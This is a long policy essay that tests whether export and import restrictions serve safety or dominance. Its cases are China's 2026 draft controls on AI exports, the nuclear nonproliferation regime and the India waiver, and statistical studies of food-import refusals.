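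China may also have become reluctant to narrow an exception that it needs. In October 2025 it required foreign companies to get a Chinese license before exporting certain products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. It based this requirement on its law on dual-use items, whereas it had earlier cited conservation. Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* notes that China announced the requirement ten days after a US rule extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, and that the Chinese measures included a similar 50% rule. That November, after Presidents Trump and Xi had met, China suspended the new controls for a year. The timing suggests bargaining more than concern for safety or a wish to lead, and the design-and-structure method could not have detected that motive.

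### The October 2026 draft on AI

China controls technology exports through a catalogue that bans some and requires a license for others. AI first appeared in it in August 2020. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* describes how the commerce ministry added items such as personalized recommendation technology three weeks after President Trump ordered a ban on dealings with ByteDance, which owns TikTok. A recommendation algorithm is unlikely to be used as a weapon, but TikTok's was the most valuable thing a buyer of the company could get.

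By the summer of 2026 the ministry was discussing much wider controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) says the talks covered both closed and open models. It also reports that a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, so officials had reason to worry about safety. But OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that regulators were also asking how to stop Western buyers from acquiring Chinese technology and promising start-ups.

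On October 16 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft that adds 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require licenses for the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

The proposed AI bans cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents for national defense, critical infrastructure and core government work. The draft would also restrict models that have at least two trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model's weights) or certain world-leading capabilities. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size, though the draft names no models.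 The list also includes some designs for AI processors and memory chips.

The controls would exempt much of the industry's ordinary business. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover installing a restricted model overseas, but not letting foreigners use one through a website, app or programming interface. They also would not apply to technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Licensing would be simplified for exports of open-source technology and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centers abroad.

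Under the draft, exporters had to register certain transfers of technology abroad from October 16, pending the final rules. Public consultation closed on November 15, and by early December there was no sign of a final list.

### Misuse, a lead or sales abroad

The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Its example was systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own and could threaten critical infrastructure. Two other explanations are that China wants to protect technology in which it leads and that it wants its companies to keep selling abroad. The ratings below are judgments about how likely each feature would be if a government had only one of these aims.

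| Feature of the draft | Preventing misuse | Protecting a lead | Selling abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bans agents built for defense and core government work | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| Exempts technology that is already public | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Exempts remote use | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Simplifies licenses for open-source exports | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
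| Simplifies licenses for Chinese-run computing centers | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Restricts "world-leading" capabilities | Possible | Likely | Unlikely |

Remote use is the most important exemption. A criminal abroad can ask a model for malicious software through an app just as well as on their own computer, but the company can monitor app customers, block dangerous requests and close accounts. It can do none of this once a customer has the weights. A government worried about misuse could therefore reasonably restrict remote use less. It would presumably also make companies check who their foreign customers are, but the published accounts of the draft mention no such condition. The US order against Anthropic, by contrast, cut off remote users first.

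Allowing remote use suits a government protecting a lead because the technology stays in Chinese hands. Foreign competitors could still distill Chinese models, as Amodei complains that Chinese companies do with American ones. The exemption also makes commercial sense because Chinese companies could keep selling to the foreign customers they have gained through low prices and improving quality.

Exempting public technology reveals little about motive, because no government can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Easier licensing for new open models is stronger evidence. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, and any competitor can study them, so a government that cared only about misuse, or only about keeping a lead, would have little reason to make licensing easier. Easier licensing does make sense if the country's companies have won foreign users by giving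 models away. The ministry could still refuse a license for a dangerous model, and its first few decisions will show whether "simplified" licensing means a faster review or automatic approval.

The two limits on models also suggest different motives. Two trillion parameters is an absolute threshold, which fits a safety motive, although size, like computing power, is only a rough guide to danger. "World-leading" is a relative threshold, which fits a dominance motive better, since a Chinese model that could break into power stations would be just as dangerous if an American one could do it better. The best safety argument for the relative threshold, as for the one-year delay in the American quotas, is that the newest models are the least predictable.

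The strongest evidence that the restrictions are meant to protect a lead comes from outside AI. The same draft restricts technology for making polysilicon, the raw material of solar panels. China dominates that industry, and it is hard to think of a catastrophe that foreigners could cause with polysilicon. This doesn't prove that the officials who chose the AI items had the same motive, but they were working on the same document for the same ministries.

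Some combination of the three aims fits the draft best. Analysts at the consultancy Trivium China said in July that Beijing was trying to balance its models' competitiveness against security risks, among other priorities. The bans on defense agents and sensitive data look like ordinary protection of state secrets, which almost any government would want. The rest of the draft seems to keep the most valuable know-how in China while still allowing the sales, and preventing misuse explains less of it than the ministry's statement suggests.

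### Limits on developers inside China

The rare earths ruling suggests also checking whether China has real domestic limits that serve the same purpose as its export limits.

China regulates its own AI companies more than the United States does. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, 2022 rules on synthetic images and text, and 2023 draft rules on generative AI, which later took effect. Companies have to submit services they offer to the public for a security assessment. But the Carnegie Endowment finds that a central goal of all three sets of rules was to control information. They mainly target the content that reaches the Chinese public rather than dangerous capabilities, such as attacking a power grid.

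The October draft itself puts no limit on a company that trains a three-trillion-parameter model in Hangzhou and sells it to other Chinese firms. If such a model can threaten critical infrastructure, China's own infrastructure is at risk too. A judge applying the conservation standard would probably find that the domestic rules are real but do little to reinforce the export controls. China could answer that its police and security services can deal with misuse at home but not abroad. That is a fair argument for some difference in treatment, and the United States could make the same one for its chip controls.

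### China's criticism of American controls

When the Biden administration announced its chip quotas in January 2025, China's foreign ministry accused it of overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing trade. Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and promised that China would embrace openness "instead of building walls, decoupling and discrimination" (Global Times, *AI is humanity's common asset*, 2025).

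China's own draft now cites national security for solar technology, a justification at least as strained as any in the American quotas. Chinese officials accuse Amodei of using talk of safety to hide a wish to dominate, and an American could make the same accusation against the draft with similar evidence.

The draft does differ from the quotas in ways that support China's position. It does not sort countries into favored and unfavored groups. A company in Kenya could still use a Chinese model through an app and download any model already released, whereas the American quotas would have limited the chips it could buy to run its own models. China's controls would mostly prevent other countries from making the technology, not from using it. That distinction matters less to countries that do not want to remain permanent customers.

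Chinese officials describe the proposed revision of the country's export catalogue as routine management of the technology trade, not directed at any specific country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Analysts quoted by Global Times add that China used to import most of its technology and now exports it as well, so it needs to update the catalogue.

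The talks behind this revision were under way within weeks of the American order against Anthropic, although China does revise the catalogue from time to time. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press, in a report republished by PBS News, that the draft could be seen as a response to Western restrictions. The draft's text is consistent with the claim that it targets no country, but licensing officials could still approve a transfer to Brazil and refuse the same one to the United States.

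We can learn more about China's motives from the analysts' argument than from the official one. If China needs more export controls because its technology has improved, the controls depend on how China compares with other countries. We would expect this if China wanted to protect a lead, but also if it feared misuse, because a weak model is not worth stealing and cannot do much harm. The two motives would lead to different policies if foreign competitors overtook China in one of the listed technologies. A government protecting a lead would then have little reason to keep the control, while one worried about misuse would keep it for as long as the technology was dangerous.

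## Nuclear supply controls and the exception for India

People disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, so anyone studying a restriction on it has to judge the danger and the motive together. Nuclear weapons are a simpler case because nobody doubts the harm they could do. Governments have controlled nuclear exports for about half a century. But the controls also give higher rank to some of those governments, which keep nuclear weapons while denying them to others.

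### Two classes of state

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 divides states into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, and the treaty lets them keep their arsenals. These five must not help others get nuclear weapons, and all other members promise never to seek them (Gibbons, 2021). They also accept *safeguards*, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get a recognized right to nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

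Article III.2 of the treaty forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to states in the second class unless the material is under safeguards. The Wilson Center's *The Making of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1974-1976* points out that this rule did not cover know-how and did not bind France, a major supplier that had not signed the treaty. In May 1974 India set off what it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion", using plutonium from a reactor Canada had sold it. Seven suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on limits on nuclear exports.

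The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are voluntary, and it decides by consensus. At first it required safeguards only on what its members supplied. After the Gulf War revealed the extent of Iraq's nuclear program, it demanded "full-scope" safeguards, which cover every nuclear facility in the buyer's country. India kept some facilities for making weapons, so it could not meet that condition.

### Fewer bombs or a closed club

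The safety argument for these rules is that each new nuclear state adds ways for a war or an accident to start. Five nuclear states form 10 pairs that could fight each other, and today's nine form 36. If each pair had a 1-in-1,000 chance of nuclear war each year, going from five states to nine would raise the yearly risk from about 1% to about 3.5%. The actual risk varies enormously between pairs, and Britain and France, for example, hardly threaten each other. But each new arsenal also adds a chance of accident or theft.

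Some scholars reject this argument. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that "more may be better" because nuclear weapons make states cautious, as Julia Macdonald recalls in a set of reviews of nuclear scholarship (Maddux and Macdonald 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*).

Jaswant Singh made a similar point when he defended India's five nuclear tests of May 1998. He argued that the five recognized powers evidently believe in deterrence, since they insist on keeping their weapons, and asked why it would work in the West but not in India. He added that most of the world already lives under some form of nuclear protection. Japan and South Korea rely on American weapons, while Africa and southern Asia have no such guarantee. In 1995 the treaty's members extended it permanently and without conditions, which in his view made the five powers' arsenals legitimate forever. He called the result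 "nuclear apartheid" and demanded either disarmament or equal security for all countries.

Part of the answer is that deterrence can work well between any two states and still fail somewhere more often as the number of pairs grows. But that is also a reason for the five recognized nuclear states to disarm, so it cannot justify having two classes of states. The dividing line is the date of a state's first test, which has nothing to do with how carefully it guards its weapons. The best defense of that line is practical, because the superpowers would not have signed a treaty that disarmed them.

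Singh's best evidence is about enforcement. He accused China of helping Pakistan with its nuclear weapons in flagrant violation of the treaty, and complained that nuclear powers that do this face no penalty. Governments concerned only with safety would want to punish a careless supplier however powerful it was, though they too would find it difficult to punish a great power.

The treaty's origins are evidence against the idea that strong states simply imposed it. Gibbons notes that Ireland and other states were calling for such an agreement in the 1950s, before the superpowers had decided they wanted one. Ireland would give up little under the unequal rules if it never wanted a bomb, and it would be safer if its neighbors went without one too. The treaty's permanent extension fits Singh's reading better. *A subtle call to greatness* describes how American diplomats outmaneuvered others at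 the 1995 conference and so "seized control" of the regime.

Safety and dominance motives both appear in secret American papers from the 1970s. According to the Wilson Center, a discussion paper written for Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's staff in July 1974 based the whole nonproliferation policy on the danger of nuclear war and instability. It added that the spread of nuclear capabilities would make other nations feel more independent, "diminishing American influence". It was written for colleagues, with little reason to disguise motives, so it is better evidence than a public statement. Nobody outside government has comparable papers on AI chips yet.

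### Why a cartel can make the world safer

Scholars have usually explained the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either as a cartel that the superpowers forced on everyone else or as a grand bargain that most states accepted because it made them safer. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) argues that neither explanation is complete without the other.

They assume that most states would rather give up nuclear weapons than live in a world where many states have them. A few states want the weapons regardless and have to be stopped. Coercing them would strain a superpower acting alone, and its rival could exploit the effort. The two superpowers therefore have to collude, which is feasible only if most states comply without being forced.

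An example with invented numbers shows how these assumptions combine. Suppose that stopping one state determined to build a bomb takes 6 units of effort, and that the benefit to each superpower is worth 4. Neither will do it alone, but if they split the effort, each contributes 3 units and comes out ahead. Suppose also that neither will contribute more than 12 units in total. Together they can then stop four states. If three states insist on building a bomb, the superpowers can stop them all, and the other states can safely abstain. If fifteen insist, eleven will succeed, and states that had been willing to abstain may decide to build one too.

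Coe and Vaynman also address why the superpowers did not start enforcing nonproliferation earlier. They think that each superpower saw advantages in helping some of its clients get nuclear weapons until well into the 1960s. Then France and China, which had recently acquired nuclear weapons, became difficult allies. Both superpowers concluded that the problems with nuclear-armed allies outweighed the benefits, and they became willing to commit resources to enforcement.

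If the theory is right, both superpowers should have pressured states that refused to join the treaty or broke its rules, and neither should have helped such states on the other's side. Coe and Vaynman support these predictions with archival records of the treaty negotiations and a data set of how the superpowers reacted to these states. Their theory also implies that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, although earlier studies had cast doubt on this.

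The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald's collection, doubts that unruly allies were the main cause. He thinks the superpowers changed course because each could now destroy the other and Moscow feared a West German bomb. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested in 1974, Moscow did not criticize it, partly because a nuclear India might help to balance China. That silence fits poorly with the theory that the superpowers consistently colluded, although the Soviet Union joined the suppliers' group soon afterwards.

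Whichever account is right, self-interested enforcement can benefit states outside the cartel. Economists normally object to cartels because restricting output hurts customers, but it may help bystanders when the product endangers them. If the superpowers stop Argentina from building a bomb to stay dominant themselves, Brazil is still safer and has less reason to build its own. Francis Gavin, another scholar of American nuclear policy whom Maddux and Macdonald quote, thinks that national interest drives the policy and that global security may be a welcome by-product.

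The benefit lasts only while the cartel's interests match everyone else's. Its members have no reason to give up their own arsenals, and they may make exceptions for countries that are useful to them.

### What India got in 2008

On September 6, 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India, which had tested weapons in 1974 and 1998 and still refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group's members could now sell India nuclear fuel, reactors and technology. The group's *Public Statement* (2008) records that members had discussed an American draft and adopted the final version by consensus.

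*Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) lists what India had done to earn the exception. India had agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to the IAEA. It had also adopted the group's export rules, promised not to spread the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and continued its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. Members could sell only to civilian facilities under safeguards, and the group's existing limits still applied to sales of the most sensitive technology.

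The non-proliferation case for the waiver is that India was not going to disarm, so the choice was between inspecting some of its facilities and inspecting very few. India's plan put 14 of 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, under safeguards. The waiver also rewarded a state that had not shared its nuclear technology. *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008) describes the waiver as recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials".

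Opponents thought the exception rewarded India for refusing to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called it a "nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". India was short of uranium, so buying foreign fuel for its civilian reactors would leave more of its own uranium for weapons. States that had given up nuclear weapons to qualify for nuclear trade could also ask what they had gained, since India now had both the weapons and the trade.

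The strategic case for the exception was that the United States wanted India as a partner, especially as China grew stronger. Jaswant Singh had promoted this idea in 1998, when he wrote that a more powerful India would contribute to a stable balance of power in Asia. Nuti thinks that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration had a more urgent priority than non-proliferation and adjusted its policy accordingly. The *Statement on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India* by WILPF, a women's peace organization, accuses the United States of using "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that objected.

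The waiver also created a chance to make money. It mentions India's energy needs, and France and the United States both signed nuclear agreements with India within about a month. American companies did poorly, largely because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. Nobody could have known this in 2008, so it is weak evidence about motive.

| Feature of the waiver | If the aim was non-proliferation | If the aim was strategic or commercial gain |
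| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales only to inspected civilian facilities | Likely | Possible |
| Limits on the most sensitive technology stay | Likely | Possible |
| No limit on India's production of weapons material | Less likely | Likely |
| No stated penalty for another test | Unlikely | Likely |
| Names India instead of setting conditions that any state could meet | Less likely | Likely |

Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) reports that the waiver does not directly mention future Indian tests. The waiver notes India's voluntary halt to testing and lets any member call for consultations if circumstances require them, but it does not say that trade would stop if India tested again. A group worried mainly about weapons would have wanted to include that penalty. But India would probably have refused, and a negotiator who valued the inspections might have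 given way.

Suppose that 20% of governments concerned mainly with non-proliferation would have exempted India, compared with 50% of those concerned mainly with strategy or trade. Suppose also that, having decided on an exemption, 40% of the non-proliferation group and 80% of the strategy or trade group would have named India instead of writing general conditions. Starting from even odds that non-proliferation was the main motive for the waiver, the decision to exempt India lowers the odds to 2:5, and the choice to name India lowers them to 1:5, or about a 17% chance. This estimate doesn't apply to the rules that made the waiver necessary.

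The waiver is also hard to square with the simplest version of Jaswant Singh's argument. If the five powers had been guarding a closed club, they would have blocked the waiver, but they approved it. The treaty still does not recognize India as a nuclear-weapon state, but the United States seems to have cared more about its own position against China than about keeping the club exclusive. An observer who suspects a dominance motive therefore has to ask whom the restricting state wants to dominate.

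### Pakistan's request

Pakistan had also tested weapons, stayed outside the treaty and wanted nuclear power stations. It asked the United States for a deal like India's, but President George W. Bush refused in March 2006, saying the two countries had different needs and histories. The suppliers never gave Pakistan a waiver.

Safety explains this well. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had run a network that sold bomb-making technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and India had no comparable record. But strategy would also explain it, because Pakistan had close ties to China and could not serve as a counterweight to it. Earlier U.S. treatment of Pakistan shows how much strategy could matter. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington needed Pakistan's help. Hal Brands, another reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald's collection, quotes President Carter's defense secretary, Harold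 Brown, as saying at the time that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear program but would "set that aside for the time being".

China later made an exception for its own friend, as the United States had for India. It sold Pakistan two more reactors, arguing that an agreement from before China joined the group in 2004 covered them.

India and Pakistan have both applied to join the group, and according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it has turned both down because they are not members of the treaty. That general rule treated the two countries alike, but the group's exception benefited only India. Khan's exports could justify that difference, but the group never published criteria that Pakistan could try to meet.

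### Restraining South Korea

Suppliers have also refused sensitive technology to allies. In the mid-1970s South Korea's military ruler, Park Chung-hee, had a secret weapons program and was negotiating to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Burr (2017) recounts the episode from declassified documents in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*. Park had begun to doubt American protection after President Nixon decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country. South Korean officials said the plant was for research. An American official replied that in a year of uninterrupted operation the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs.

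The suppliers differed in how much they put at risk. Canada pressed South Korea to ratify the treaty as a condition of buying a Canadian reactor. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* describes a plan to warn Seoul that it could lose an American loan for its second US-built reactor, which would also have hurt an American exporter. France was willing to give up the deal if Seoul compensated the French company, and one French official remarked that there "wasn't much money" in such sales. France's consent is therefore weak evidence of any motive. The American threat is somewhat better evidence, although the government would lose nothing if the threat worked.

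It largely worked. Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* reports that Park ended the talks with France in early 1976 and suspended the weapons program that December, though some activity continued.

In another memo, Lodal and Elliott privately gave the likely reactions of North Korea, China and the Soviet Union to a South Korean bomb as a reason to stop the plant. They expected North Korea to demand the same capability from its allies, and thought that China and the Soviet Union might see a threat to their own territory. This is a safety motive, because a state that only wanted to be stronger than its enemies might have welcomed a bomb that worried them.

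But Coe and Vaynman's theory also predicts that a government will put pressure on allies to keep its influence over them. Park wanted a bomb so that he would not have to depend on Washington, and a government that valued its influence would have wanted him to stay dependent. Restraining an ally is therefore evidence against a wish to outgun rivals, but it is consistent with a wish to control allies. Likewise, the American quotas on AI chips of January 2025 covered many allies, but that alone does not show that they were a safety measure.

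### From uranium to AI chips

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Several propose controlling AI chips much as suppliers control uranium, partly because few companies can make the chips.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes denying chips to "rogue actors", a term it uses for terrorist groups and small pariah states. It also proposes protecting model weights from theft and training AI systems to refuse dangerous requests. It relies on deterrence among the great powers, each of which could sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. This argument supports a ban on sales to terrorists much better than the American ban on selling the best chips to all of China.

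The same paper urges states to use AI to strengthen their armies and economies, and predicts that having advanced chips will help determine national power. It therefore combines safety with competition, as the 1974 American discussion paper did.

The nuclear case shows that controls adopted for selfish reasons can still prevent harm, though this defense is weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. A cartel of suppliers helps others only if the product it withholds is dangerous to them, and Hatz notes that governments do not agree about the risks of AI the way they agreed about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Chips also have far more civilian uses than plutonium. A country that cannot buy them may lose medical research and ordinary business software along with any weapons, so the restriction has to prevent more harm to be justified.

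The lesson about exceptions also applies to chip controls. If a government says it restricts chips for safety, an observer can check whether its exemptions follow published conditions or go to named friendly countries, and whether an unfriendly country that met the same conditions would qualify.

Collusion between superpowers has no parallel in AI so far. The United States and the Soviet Union both had the bomb, and both lost something when others got it. American chip controls, by contrast, are directed mainly at the other AI superpower. Hatz describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues about the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux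 and colleagues doubt that AI can have a similar agreement until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that growing rivalry among the great powers is eroding even the nuclear version.

The technology differs too. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues warn that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They also point out that releasing a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. If a developer publishes the weights, other people can use the model without the chips that trained it, so controlling chips would protect much less than controlling plutonium does.

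Some of the proposals try to avoid the unfairness that Jaswant Singh complained about. According to Hatz, Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, and suggest a version of the NPT that shares the benefits of AI more widely. "Chips for Peace" (O'Keefe, 2024) would require member states to regulate the most capable AI systems at home, share the benefits of AI with each other, and deny chips to states that stay out. The NPT never put the five nuclear powers' own weapons under comparable control, so a government that accepted such limits on its own AI companies would give better evidence of a safety motive than those powers have.

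## Refused food imports: a statistical test for hidden protectionism

An inspector who turns away a shipment of shrimp may be protecting consumers, or protecting American shrimpers from competition. An observer can't tell which from one refusal, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refuses thousands of shipments a year, enough to check what makes refusals rise and fall. The observer then has less need to guess how a safety-minded government would behave, or to infer a rule's purpose from its design as the WTO judges did.

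In *Hidden protectionism?*, Grundke and Moser (2019) tested whether protectionism influenced US refusals of food imports from 2002 to 2014. They reasoned that a recession increases demand for protection from foreign competitors but doesn't make foreign food more dangerous. If inspectors become stricter when unemployment rises, protectionism is a possible reason.

Economists disagree about the first half of this argument, that trade protection rises in bad times. In a summary on VoxEU, Grundke and Moser mention one study that found no such tendency since the Second World War, and another that found the United States used more temporary trade barriers when its economy weakened.

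### How the FDA refuses a shipment

The FDA must prove a violation to keep a domestic product off the market, but it can refuse an import that only "appears to violate" a standard. It inspects about 1% of the imports it is responsible for, and chooses them partly by the past record of the country, product and company. In most inspections, an officer looks at and smells the goods. In the rest, a laboratory tests a sample. Grundke and Moser expected protectionism to show up mainly in refusals without a laboratory test, because those depend most on the officer's judgment.

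The detailed figures are in the working-paper version, *Hidden Protectionism?* (Grundke and Moser, 2016), which matches each refusal to trade data for 93 product groups from 170 countries. The refusal records give the date, exporter, product and reason, but not the shipment's value. They cover everything the FDA regulates, not only food, and the two most frequently refused groups were drugs and medical devices.

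### Refusals during the recession

US unemployment averaged 5.3% from 2002 to 2007 and 8.3% from 2008 to 2012. FDA inspections roughly doubled, from under 140,000 in 2008 to nearly 280,000 in 2011. For a given product from a given poorer country, refusals were about 6% higher in 2008–2012 than in the other years. For rich countries they did not change. (The rich countries are the members of the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy economies, as it stood in the early 1990s.)

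Grundke and Moser also estimated how much refusals reduce trade. Their model predicts a country's sales of a product from sales in the previous two years and refusals in the previous year. It uses only changes over time, which removes permanent differences between countries and products, and it controls for anything that affects all exporters in the same year. Products that sell more also attract more inspections and therefore more refusals, which would distort the estimate. To remove this effect, the model relies on the part of each year's refusals that older refusals predict.

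For all countries together, 10% more refusals reduced imports by about 1.3%, though this result was only marginally significant. The next table splits this effect by exporter and type of inspection. Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant.

| Type of refusal | Poorer countries, 2002–2014 | Poorer countries, 2008–2012 | Rich countries, 2002–2014 | Rich countries, 2008–2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
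| No laboratory test | **−2.5%** | **−5%** | +1% | −1% |
| Laboratory test | +1.5% | +3% | −1% | −4% |

Grundke and Moser estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in refusals costs the average poorer country $2.8 billion in exports in the short run and about $5 billion in the long run. These sums look too high, because Grundke and Moser also report that poorer countries together sold the United States about $250 billion of these goods a year, an average of about $1.7 billion for each of the 144 countries in the estimate. The percentages are safer to rely on than the dollar estimates.

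Even the percentages are weak evidence of motive by themselves, since a refusal costs the exporter money whatever the inspector's reason. The doubling of the effect during the crisis is more suggestive, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true figure for those years could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 10%. By one of the two standard tests, older refusals also predicted newer ones poorly in the crisis years. The best evidence about motive is therefore that refusals rose by 6%, and only for poorer countries.

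### Other explanations for the rise

Congress gave the FDA more money after 2008, and more inspectors will find more violations. The model of trade accounts for this by comparing exporters within the same year, but the 6% figure does not, because the budget and unemployment rose together and Grundke and Moser could not separate their effects. A bigger budget could also explain why refusals rose only for poorer countries, because the FDA sends its inspectors where it has found problems before, and poorer countries already had far more refusals.

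Imported goods may have become more dangerous during the crisis, since suppliers short of money might cut corners. Grundke and Moser cite a study that found no fall in the quality of US imports in that period, but economists' measures of quality need not track safety. *How Do Import Refusals for Pathogen Violations Respond to a Recession?* (2020) found that the share of FDA refusals due to dangerous microbes changed around the recession of 2007 to 2009. Either the food or how officials inspected it may have changed, so we can't safely assume that the danger stayed constant.

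Refusals might have risen because the United States bought more from risky countries or industries. Grundke and Moser address most of this problem by comparing the same product from the same country over time. Their crisis result also held when they allowed for separate trends in each broad sector and each country.

New, stricter standards would produce more refusals even if enforcement did not change. Grundke and Moser controlled for the new standards the US government had reported to the WTO, and the results barely changed.

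**Harder-working inspectors.** Inspectors who fear losing their jobs in a recession may work harder. Grundke and Moser ask why they would do so only for goods from poorer countries. The reply, as with budgets, is that extra effort finds more problems where there are more to find.

The test is also hard to interpret because two events during the crisis years would make an honest inspector stricter with poorer countries. In 2008, Chinese infant milk contaminated with melamine, an industrial chemical, caused a worldwide scare, and in January 2011 President Obama signed a law requiring the FDA to inspect more foreign food factories. Grundke and Moser's trade result for all years held when they left out China, but that doesn't remove the scare's effect on how inspectors treated other countries.

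The absence of a laboratory test is also weaker evidence of discretion than it seems, because an officer can establish either of the two most common reasons for refusal from the paperwork. These were that a drug or device was missing from a required list and that a drug lacked approval.

A more direct test would compare products, such as catfish, that compete with a strong American industry with products that Americans hardly make. Protectionism should affect the first group much more, while a bigger budget or a food scare should affect both. Grundke and Moser do not report this comparison. They conclude that their results are "consistent with" hidden protectionism but do not prove it, which seems right.

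### Shocks that come one country at a time

A recession hits every exporter at once, so anything else that happened in the same years could also explain a rise in refusals. Kim, Perlman and Zeng (2024), in *The politics of rejection*, avoid much of this problem by using political disputes, which arise with different countries in different months. They tested whether China refuses more food from a country after a dispute with it, using 25,449 Chinese refusals of food from 138 trading partners between 2011 and 2019.

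They measured tension with software that finds hostile events in news reports and scores their severity. They counted only events involving military forces or equipment, and left out events about trade. They compared each country with itself at other times, and controlled for whatever affected all countries in a given month and for the volume of food the country sold to China. They also controlled for real danger, measured by the number of animals at risk from recent disease outbreaks in the exporting country.

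Both political tension and safety risks increased China's refusals of imported food. When a country's tension score doubled, refusals of its food the next month rose by 6.5% to 12.4% of the average. When the number of animals at risk doubled, refusals rose by 4.3% to 5.7%. These figures don't show which motive was stronger, because doubling the tension score isn't comparable to doubling the number of animals at risk. Tension had no clear effect on whether China refused any food from a country in a given month, but it increased the number of refusals when there were some. This is consistent with officials inspecting food routinely and tightening inspections during a dispute.

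For example, South Korea agreed in July 2016 to host an American missile defense system that China opposed. In March and April 2017, Chinese refusals of Korean food were 280% higher than in the same months of 2016, although China's written food rules had not changed. Most of the refusals were over labels and packaging.

Kim and colleagues identify the motive as punishment rather than protection of Chinese farmers. In the US study, Grundke and Moser noticed that China and Russia seemed to be among the countries that lost most from US refusals during the crisis, and that relations with both had worsened. If that pattern is real, some of the refusals that look protectionist may have had political motives.

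Baylis, Nogueira and colleagues (2022), in *Something fishy in seafood trade?*, used tariff cuts instead. A trade agreement that lowers the tariff on fish exposes European producers to more competition but doesn't make the fish less safe. After such cuts, the European Union issued more safety notifications about imported seafood, even with the volume of trade held constant. The increase was largest for the less serious health reasons, where officials presumably have the most discretion. Notifications also responded to real health risks, so here too both safety and protectionism influenced them.

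### The same test for AI restrictions

The general method is to find an event that changes one motive but not the other and see whether the restrictions change too. A strong new Chinese AI model would be useless here because it is both a competitor and a possible danger. Some other events would work better, though none is perfect.

| Event | Motive it should affect | Complication |
| --- | --- | --- |
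| A company fixes a dangerous flaw in a model | Safety | Officials may be looking for an excuse to end an unpopular order |
| Police find a chip-smuggling ring in one country | Safety | They may search hardest in countries the government already distrusts |
| A Chinese company wins customers for a harmless chip | Dominance | Its profits may pay for chips with military uses |
| A trade dispute breaks out over farm goods | Bargaining or punishment | Worse relations may also make conflict more likely |

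An investigator would need three sets of data. The first is individual license applications, whether approved, refused or withdrawn, with the date, chip, buyer, country, stated use, outcome and any conditions. The second is a dated measure of threat, such as confirmed diversions or the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, preferably from someone outside the licensing office. The third is a dated measure of rivalry, such as market shares or the gap between the best American and Chinese chips.

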